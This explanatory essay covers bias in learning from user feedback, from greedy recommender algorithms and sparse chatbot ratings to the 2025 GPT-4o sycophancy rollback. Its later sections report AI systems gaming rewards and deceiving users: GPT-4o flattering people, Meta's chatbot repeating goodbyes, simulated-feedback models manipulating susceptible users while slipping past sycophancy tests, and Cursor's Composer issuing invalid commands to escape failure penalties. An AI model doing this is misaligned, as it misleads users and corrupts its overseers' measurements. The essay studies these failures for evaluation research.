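Here X is a user's list of features, and 1{…} is 1 for users who satisfy the expression in brackets and 0 for the rest. If u is the difference between the two items' estimated coefficients, those are the users who would see the first item. The condition guarantees that these users differ in every feature, so the algorithm can estimate how each feature affects the reaction. In the film example, λ₀ is 1/6. With two items and rewards that depend linearly on the features, regret then grows logarithmically with the number of visits, the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

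The condition fails if items can differ in general appeal, which adds the same amount to every user's reaction. Suppose 10% of users click on item A, and individual taste moves this by at most two percentage points either way. Item B would average 15%, but by chance few early users clicked on it, so the algorithm estimates 2%. It therefore predicts that even B's biggest fans are less likely to click on B than A's least enthusiastic viewers are to click on A, and it never shows B again. This is a serious limitation because almost every catalogue contains some items that appeal more to everybody.

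The guarantee also fails with more than two items. In the film example, suppose A has a slope of 1 and B a slope of −1. A third item, C, has a true slope of 2 but an estimated slope of 0.2. The algorithm therefore ranks A above C for every comedy fan and B above C for every action fan. It stops showing C, although C is the best choice for half of the audience. For more than two items, Bastani and colleagues prove only that the greedy algorithm succeeds with some probability, which tends to fall as the number of items rises.

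In their tests on four medical datasets, the greedy algorithm did best or tied for best on three and got stuck on the fourth. One of the three involved dosing the blood thinner warfarin, where the algorithm did well because it never assigned the high dose, which was best for very few patients. With a limited number of patients, the losses from learning who needed that dose would have outweighed the gains. Given enough patients, the algorithms that explored would have overtaken the greedy one. A recommender that ignores items for small audiences could likewise look good in a short test.

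Bastani and colleagues suggest starting greedily, checking whether each item reaches a varied enough set of users, and switching to an algorithm that explores if one doesn't. In simulations with two items that differed in general appeal, the switch happened in only 69 of 1,000 runs in one setting and 139 in another, and the combined method did better than always exploring or never exploring. But an item that is worse for everybody will always trigger the switch, and a large catalogue probably has many such items.

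Slivkins and colleagues explain more generally why greedy algorithms get stuck. They define a decoy as a false belief that makes an inferior item look best but is right about how that item performs. In the system that always shows A, the belief that A gets 10% and B gets 2% is a decoy if B would actually get 30%. Showing A keeps confirming the 10% and never tests the 2%. Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy algorithm starting with one observation of each item in each context has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck on a decoy forever. If the only assumption is that similar users react similarly, decoys exist in almost every case. Greedy algorithms seem to succeed only when users are varied and their reactions follow a simple formula, such as a linear one.

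A greedy algorithm produces a deterministic log even if it finds the best item for every user, so evaluating a different policy from that log still depends on a model.

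## Chatbot quality estimated from the few users who rate it

Random recommendations produce useful data only if people react to them, and most people don't give ratings. Chatbots usually have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. The simplest way for a company to estimate how often its assistant satisfies people is to count the clicks on each button.

User ratings of one deployed language model implied a quality of 34%, when the true figure was reportedly 83%. A May 2026 paper on correcting sparse feedback cites these figures from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. This is a defensive publication, which describes an invention publicly so that nobody else can patent it. The abstract claims unbiased quality assessments but doesn't explain how the 83% was established. It could come from human graders,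 another model or the proposed correction itself. The example therefore illustrates how far ratings could mislead, but it is only weak evidence that they did.

### From a conversation to a rating

Selection starts before anyone rates a conversation, because people choose whether to use the assistant and what to ask it. Someone who once got bad tax advice, for example, will probably not ask it another tax question. These two choices don't bias an estimate of how well the assistant does in the conversations it has, because they determine which conversations those are. They matter when a company applies the estimate to new customers or new tasks.

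The bias within existing conversations comes from which users rate and which replies prompt a rating. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google and found ratings on 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations.

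*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that people may mostly rate replies that were notably helpful or notably bad. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, drew two samples of about 100,000 conversations, one from all conversations and one from only the rated ones. It relied mainly on the first because the second might have "strong selection bias".

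The design of the buttons also affects what people report. In user tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily used the thumbs buttons for unhelpful replies. But some who were asked to report something more serious, such as a harmful reply, looked for another way to do it, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. The worst replies may therefore be underrepresented among those rated thumbs-down. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users and concludes that the interface encourages simple, frequent feedback. Everyone in that survey had already submitted feedback, so we can't learn from it why most people never do.

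Ratings are missing at random if, among conversations that look alike in the log, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. A company could then calculate the thumbs-up share for each topic and average these shares, weighting each topic by its total number of conversations. If dissatisfied users rate more often even within a topic, the ratings are missing not at random, like the reactions in a recommender's log, and the thumbs-up share for each topic is biased.

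### What 200 ratings can mean

Suppose the assistant has 10,000 conversations and users rate 2% of them, giving 68 thumbs-up and 132 thumbs-down. The thumbs-up share is 34%. Here are three situations that would produce exactly these ratings:

| Dissatisfied users rate | Satisfied users | Share of them who rate | Dissatisfied users | Share of them who rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 times as often | 8,300 | 0.8% | 1,700 | 7.8% |
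| Equally often | 3,400 | 2.0% | 6,600 | 2.0% |
| Half as often | 2,050 | 3.3% | 7,950 | 1.7% |

True satisfaction is 83% in the first row, 34% in the second and about 20% in the third. In general, if q is the true share of satisfied users, p the thumbs-up share, and k how many times as often dissatisfied users rate,

q / (1 − q) = k · p / (1 − p)

The log gives p but not k, however many ratings it contains.

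Without any assumption about which users rate, the Manski bounds on the share of satisfied users are 0.7%, if all the users who didn't rate are dissatisfied, and 98.7%, if they are all satisfied.

### A Bayesian correction

The May 2026 paper tries to recover q with a hierarchical Bayesian model. It first sorts conversations into topics, by turning each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping prompts whose numbers are close. It drops conversations that fit no group. For each topic, it counts the conversations n, the ratings m and the thumbs-up y. If satisfied users in that topic rate at a rate s and dissatisfied users at a rate d, the counts should roughly satisfy

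m / n = q · s + (1 − q) · d

y / n = q · s

There are two equations and three unknowns, so the counts alone can't determine q, as the paper acknowledges.

The model uses priors to supply the missing information. Priors are probability distributions that express what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. One prior puts s at around 7%, give or take a factor of about 1.6. Under another, dissatisfied users rate around 2.5 times as often as satisfied users, give or take a factor of about 1.8. The prior for q is deliberately vague.

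A computer then draws thousands of combinations of q, s and d, favouring those that fit both the counts and the priors. The average q among these draws is the estimate for the topic. In a hierarchical model, the topics' values also come from shared distributions, so ratings from other topics help estimate the values for a topic with few ratings. The last step is to average the topic estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings.

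The paper tests this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with four model answers each, which GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. Answers with at least 7 count as good. After the model dropped about half of the data because it fitted no topic, 62.5% of the remaining 10,232 answers were good. A simulation then decided which answers got a rating, with dissatisfied users up to 1, 3, 10 or 30 times as likely to rate. The errors, in percentage points, were:

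| Highest ratio in the simulation | Raw thumbs-up share | IPS, using each topic's rating rate | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The model's estimate is much more accurate than the raw share when dissatisfied users rate more often, but less accurate when they don't. With a maximum ratio of 10, the model estimated the quality at 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. In 50 repetitions, the interval always contained the true quality, but it was typically about 40 percentage points wide.

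### Where the missing information comes from

All of the improvement comes from the priors on rating habits. A similar model with vaguer priors estimated quality at 30%, which is further from the truth than the IPS estimate. Checking how well a model fits the ratings doesn't show whether its estimate is accurate. A version that assumed equal rating rates within each topic fitted almost as well as the best model, but its estimate was wrong by 26 points.

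In the simulation, the priors were close to correct. Satisfied users rated 2% to 12% of the time, averaging 7%, the centre of the prior. In the runs with a highest ratio of 10, the typical ratio was about 3, close to the prior's 2.5. The test therefore shows that the method works when the analyst has guessed people's rating habits roughly right, but not that an analyst can guess them this well for a real chatbot.

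For a live system, the paper suggests setting the priors from the company's own counts by assuming that about half of the conversations are good. In the example, 0.68% of conversations have a thumbs-up and 1.32% have a thumbs-down. If half of the users are satisfied, then 1.36% of satisfied users and 2.64% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Putting these rates back into the two equations gives a quality of 50%, as would any other counts, because the calculation starts by assuming 50%.

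The paper denies that this is circular, partly because the priors are wide. But wide priors only widen the interval and don't move its centre from 50% to 83%. The method could still help track change. If a company sets the priors once and people's rating habits stay the same, a later rise in the thumbs-up share is evidence that the assistant has improved.

### Asking people at random

The company could instead collect the missing information by asking the users in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations whether they were satisfied. If everybody answered, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, whether the assistant has a million users or a billion. Suppose, more realistically, that 300 people answer and 180 of them are satisfied. The bounds then run from 18%, if the 700 who didn't answer are all dissatisfied, to 88%, if they are all satisfied. This range is narrower than the one from volunteered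 ratings, but it still includes both 34% and 83%.

Following up with a few of the silent users helps much more. Suppose the company offers a small payment to 100 of the 700, chosen at random, and 80 reply, of whom 74 are satisfied. This suggests that between 74% and 94% of the 700 are satisfied, depending on the 20 who didn't reply. Combined with the first 300 answers, that puts overall satisfaction between 70% and 84%. Sampling error could widen this range by a few points at each end, but 34% is no longer plausible.

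These calculations assume that people answer honestly and that the payment doesn't raise their ratings. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* cites evidence that asking too often can lower satisfaction, but a thousand requests spread over millions of conversations should bother very few people. A pop-up after every conversation would bother many more and would still collect ratings only from people who choose to answer.

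### Grading a random sample

Experts or another AI model can grade every conversation in a random sample, so no ratings are missing. If the grades were reliable, 200 conversations in the UltraFeedback test would give a 95% interval about 13 points wide, a third as wide as the Bayesian model's interval from about 1,700 selected ratings. The May 2026 paper recommends such a sample as a check.

Human graders often disagree, however. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. Their agreement averaged 0.33 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. On a two-point scale, a model's grades matched the human verdict 93% of the time when all five people agreed, but only 76% of the time when the most common label had two votes.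 A model can therefore replace human graders most safely on turns where people agree.

Outside graders may also not know what the user wanted. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise their answers with and without the user's feedback. Revisions made with the feedback fixed the problem considerably more often. But when a fix had depended on the feedback, model graders frequently preferred the answer that still had the problem.

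People can also be satisfied with a conversation in which the chatbot fails to complete the task. *GAUGE* (2026) compared human ratings of customer-service conversations with an automatic check of whether the agent had completed the task. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that people rated as satisfying. This was about the same as the overall failure rate, so a good rating was almost no help in predicting whether the task was done. Even if a company knew for certain that 83% of its users were satisfied, it would still not know how many got correct help.

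### Reading the next message

People who never press a rating button may still write "that's wrong" or "thanks, that fixed it" in their next message. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of such messages to Google's coding assistant. It found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%, together more than 13 times the coverage of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the model matched their final labels in 75% of cases. The match was also only 75% for messages the model labelled neutral, by far the largest group, so it may well have missed more feedback than it found.

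Only 32 turns had both a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and a clear sentiment, so the comparison with users' own ratings rests on little data. The method also has its own selection problem, because a third of the conversations had only one user message and so no later message to read. Some of those users presumably got what they needed, and others gave up.

*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) has a better standard of comparison, because the ChatGPT users in its data had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The dataset is small, with 824 messages from 107 conversations, and 17.8% of the messages followed a marked reply. Each method's score is its average precision, which is the share of the messages it flagged that followed a marked reply, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best methods reached about 33%, and GPT-5.1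 reached about 26% when simply asked to classify the messages.

One of the best methods, a small language model trained on this data, did almost as well from the assistant's reply alone (32%) as from the user's next message (33%), so the user's words added little. A stronger model might find more in those words, but many dissatisfied users may simply go on to their next request.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public datasets. More than half of these messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Their detector, based on GPT-4o-mini, found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct. Praise was rare and didn't always mean the reply was good. Some users praised the assistant for going along with improper requests, or to encourage it to do so.

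The balance of positive and negative messages also varies greatly between systems. Google's classifier labeled about seven messages negative for every one it labeled positive. OpenAI's classifier, which also uses the next message, labeled more than four ChatGPT interactions good for every bad one by July 2025. Subject matter can't fully explain the difference, because good interactions outnumbered bad ones by 2.7 to 1 even when people used ChatGPT for technical help. The two classifiers may apply different standards, and people apparently find quality hard to judge too. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on OpenAI's study, notes that human annotators barely agreed about interaction quality in the validation sample of 149 conversations, with a kappa of 0.13.

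Engineers can learn more about what is going wrong from messages like "shorter" or "label the y-axis" than from a thumbs-down. But a company can't reliably estimate how often things go wrong from these messages unless it checks them against a random sample of users.

### Volunteers in the French government's arena

Some organizations get far more votes by building a site around voting. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the French government opened in October 2024. Visitors type any prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and can vote for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. By February 2026, the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. It used the votes and reactions to rank the models.

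Asking users to compare two answers removes part of the non-response problem. A voter who is hard to please judges both models equally harshly, so having too many such voters needn't favour either model. But a vote shows only which answer the voter preferred, and both may have been bad.

The voters also differ from chatbot users in general. They are unpaid volunteers, and Termignon and colleagues say they tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools. Many come through schools and universities, which may be why science, technology and education account for 32% of the prompts. Professional questions are probably underrepresented because the site may publish any prompt. Some visitors also write short prompts to test the models rather than to get help.

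The mix of topics that voters ask about can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A beats its only rival in 60% of votes on school questions and 40% of votes on office tasks. If 80% of the votes concern school questions, A wins 56% overall. Among users who ask about office tasks 80% of the time, it would win 44%.

The site records prompts, so an analyst could reweight the votes by topic to match another group of users. That works only if the people who vote on office tasks have the same preferences as office workers in general. The analyst cannot reweight by age, education or profession, because the site requires no account and collects no such information. This protects privacy and makes it easy to take part, but it also prevents anyone from telling whether a change in the ranking comes from the models or the voters. A national digital-skills programme has added the arena to its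 AI course and was expected to bring more than 1.5 million students to it in 2026.

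## Training on user reactions in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies use ratings to train chatbots as well as to measure satisfaction with them. A model trained to earn approval learns to produce whatever earns it, including responses people would reject on reflection. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

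### The release and the rollback

OpenAI explained the episode in a short statement in the week of the rollback and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. According to the longer statement, the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

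OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and used fresher training data.

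Before the release, tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. People also seemed to like the new model in a small A/B test that tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was more about tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, yet no release test measured it. OpenAI gave the measured results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the update.

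### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

The sequence of events, the new reward signal and the favourable test results are matters of record, but the cause of the sycophancy is less certain. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the later one it more cautiously gave an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had "likely" amplified the problem. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happens broadly.

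Changes that look harmless separately could do damage together. Suppose a reply that corrects the user scores 0.2 points higher than an agreeable reply on the main signal, but 0.3 points lower on predicted thumbs. If the thumbs signal gets 30% of the weight, the correction still scores higher overall, by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.05 points. Another change that halved the correction's lead on the main signal would also leave the correction ahead if it were made alone. With both changes, the agreeable reply scores 0.02 points higher.

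OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal mattered.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase for some updates.

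### A controlled comparison at Meta

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI did not. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can add to a reply from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions, counting every reply without a heart as a negative example, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned live users to one of three chatbots that differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions:

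| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a separate model that imitates expert judges, not from the live test. Han and colleagues calculated statistical significance as if every prompt were independent, although one person may write many. Under a stricter calculation, the 28% increase would probably still be significant, but the 9.7% increase (p = 0.034) might not be.

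Training on approval therefore raised approval. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. People tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who weren't leaving.

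A user's wish to end the conversation leads to both the chatbot's goodbye and the user's heart reaction, so much of the association between them is probably due to confounding. The original chatbot presumably seldom said goodbye mid-conversation, so the reward model would have had little evidence of how people react to a goodbye at that point.

### Replies that never repeat

The second problem is one of support. A language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) of a reply at random from a set of probabilities. Unless the system excludes unlikely tokens before the draw, every possible reply has some chance of appearing, so the support condition is technically met. But if each token in a 200-token reply had a probability of 50%, the whole reply would have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so the log will almost never contain the same long reply twice.

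IPS uses an old model's log to estimate how a new model would perform. It weights each logged reply by the product, across all its tokens, of the new model's probability divided by the old model's. If the new model gives each token in a 200-token reply 5% more probability, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it gives each token 5% less, the weight is about 1/28,000.

Most replies are less extreme, because the new model makes some of their tokens more likely and others less likely. If each token's ratio is equally likely to be 1.05 or 0.95, the effective sample size falls by a factor of only 1.6. With ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, it falls by a factor of about 2,500. Reweighting can therefore work for a small update to a model but not for a substantial one.

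Reward models get around this by learning which features of a reply people like. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out what this requires by treating preference learning as causal inference. A person sees a prompt x and two replies, y and y′, and picks one. The usual model of that choice is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

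Here r is the reward the person assigns to a reply. If one reply's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the person picks it 73% of the time. The pair of replies corresponds to the item shown in a recommender's log.

Since nearly every text is unique, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require support for features instead of whole texts. They assume that a limited set of features, such as truthfulness and length, determines the reward, and that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. A reward model can then predict reactions to a new reply from reactions to other replies with the same features.

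### Features that go together

They tested what happens when some combinations are rare. Using the UltraFeedback dataset, they created artificial preferences that depended one quarter on a reply's truthfulness and three quarters on how well it followed instructions. They trained reward models on 15,000 pairs of replies, without giving them the two scores, and varied how strongly the two qualities went together:

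| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the two qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The last column covers pairs in which one reply is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. These pairs are harder to judge even without correlation, but the gap between the columns grows from about 5 points to about 10 as the correlation rises. The ordinary test on similar pairs barely shows the problem. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since the correlation in the whole dataset is 0.63.

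The same thing could easily happen with agreement and correctness. If users are right most of the time, a reply that agrees with them is usually correct, and the two differ only when the user is mistaken. A reward model trained on few such conversations may learn to reward agreement and still do well on a test set with the same mix of conversations.

### Users who choose their prompts and their model

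As with recommenders, hidden confounding is a smaller problem than it first appears if the training data include everything the model received. If ChatGPT's memory contains the fact that someone is a doctor, and the training data leave the memory out, the reward model will see technical replies doing well without seeing that they went to doctors. (Criteo's simulated team made the same mistake by dropping a feature that its system had used.)

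Comparisons between models are more vulnerable to selection effects. When users can choose a model, those who enjoy flattery may choose the one that flatters, and its thumbs-up share will overstate how much other users would like it. An A/B test avoids this bias by assigning users to models at random.

Users, however, write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about specialized topics and like the jargon-filled replies they get. A company may want to know whether other people would like such replies to their own questions, but few of them have received any.

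To study this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a dataset of conversations in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The two groups had written very different prompts. Other researchers had added artificial labels for how each group would have judged the other's conversations, so it was possible to vary how closely prompts matched the rater's goal. The accuracy of three reward models on mismatched prompts was:

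| Training prompts that match the rater's goal | Basic model | Separate outputs for each goal | Separate outputs and a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The penalty in the last column discourages the model from relying on features that reveal the rater's goal. It helps if the training data contain some mismatched prompts. When they contain none, no change to the model can make up for the missing data. The penalty doesn't help, and all three models do little better than guessing, even though they are right 64% to 68% of the time on matched prompts.

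The real situation is probably harder, because these models were given each rater's goal, which a company usually doesn't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts to raters at random, asking people to explain their choices, and generating pairs of replies that differ in a single feature.

### Users who change with the model

The condition that users behave the same way under every policy is implausible for an assistant that people use every day. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and personal. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

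In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because people had come to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Yet those with the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. A company that trained on first-session ratings would overestimate how much people would enjoy a warm chatbot a month later, and would create some of the later demand for it.

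Warmth isn't the same as sycophancy, so these figures don't apply directly to GPT-4o. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, which suggests that repeated use can change people even when the chatbot has no memory of those conversations. If the training data also cover many sessions, the time-varying confounding in Google's and Pandora's studies applies to them.

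People may also rate strategically once they learn what the buttons do, like the participant in the music player experiment who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated. OpenAI said in its first statement that it planned to let users influence conversations directly through real-time feedback, which would give them more reason to rate strategically.

Interference arises because everyone shares the model, so ratings from people who enjoy flattery change the replies other people get. An A/B test between two fixed models avoids this problem. If the models keep learning from each other's users during the test, each can benefit from data that the other's replies generated, as recommender algorithms do when they train on one log.

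### Approval from susceptible users

An average can also hide what happens to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful replies. Even when only 2% of the users did this, the model learned to recognize them and treat them differently. Standard tests for sycophancy often failed to detect the change. Filtering the training data helped in some settings but encouraged subtler manipulation in others.

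This early result with simulated people shows what can happen, but not how often. It also explains why a favourable A/B test is weak reassurance. If approval rose by 30 points among 2% of users and stayed the same among the rest, the average would rise by 0.6 points, which would look like a modest improvement.

Later evidence from real ratings is mixed. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or take over their moral judgments and personal decisions. Conversations with such signs received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice or judgment in ways that often led to regret. Users seem to rate a conversation down when they notice the harm, and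 they can't easily notice that one of their beliefs is false.

These comparisons are between different conversations and don't include ratings of other replies the assistant could have given. The same study also had one of the preference models used in training pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts. Its choices were about as likely as random ones to encourage this kind of dependence. So the bias in raw ratings may not carry over in full to a model that also learns from other signals, but the preference model did little to reduce the behaviour either.

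### What the A/B test measured

OpenAI's A/B test had an advantage over everything that an analyst can do with a log, because the company assigned the model itself. Let S be a user's short-term approval and W what the user would want on reflection, with full information. The test identifies the first of these differences but not the second:

E( S(new) ) − E( S(old) )

E( W(new) ) − E( W(old) )

Suppose that users are mistaken about something in 10% of conversations. The old model corrects them, and 50% approve. In the other conversations 80% approve, so the average is 77%. The new model gets 80% approval in all conversations. It may have learned to correct people more tactfully, or it may have stopped correcting them. The test shows a gain of 3 points either way, however many users take part.

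Experiments have found that people can approve more of a chatbot that serves their interests less well. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about AI flattery, describes one such experiment with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in March 2026. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people were more certain that they had been right in a personal conflict and less willing to apologize. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Not every apology is deserved, but a chatbot that sides with everyone can't help people judge when they owe one.

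Measuring retention instead of ratings would not necessarily help. Han and colleagues chose the Love reaction partly because new users who gave it more often were more likely to be active in their second week. This is a correlation, and those users may have been more enthusiastic from the start. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots made people want more AI companionship without improving their health.

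A company could run the same kind of randomized test but measure different outcomes. It could check how often each model endorses a false claim, as OpenAI's new sycophancy tests presumably do, ask people weeks later whether the advice was good, or measure effects outside the chat. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, chosen at random. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others (p = 0.03) and spent more time with people, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers, and the trial compared using assistants with not using them, rather than one version with another. But ratings of individual answers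 would not have detected this effect, since 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity and had no reason to mark down a useful answer for leaving them lonelier.

### Training on deployment feedback in 2026

Developers still learn from users. *Who's in Charge?*, which Anthropic published with outside researchers in January 2026, notes that human feedback remains central to training, although training now often includes artificial data based on written principles.

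The coding company Cursor has gone further, turning users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. Frequent releases keep the training data close to what the current model would write, so the enormous weights produced by old logs rarely arise. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. In A/B tests, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

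Composer also learned to exploit how Cursor collected the data. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty for failing. The data were missing not at random, and the model's own behavior had caused the selection. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written, and Cursor had to change the reward again.

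Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because people trying to get something done will object. They write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This is more plausible for code than for personal advice. A programmer whose program crashes will soon find out that the edit was bad, but someone who wrongly believes that a friend was to blame for a quarrel may never find out. Even with code, users can overlook a security flaw and keep the edit. Cursor expects its agents to work for hours between messages, which will make reactions rarer but let people judge a finished result instead of a single edit.
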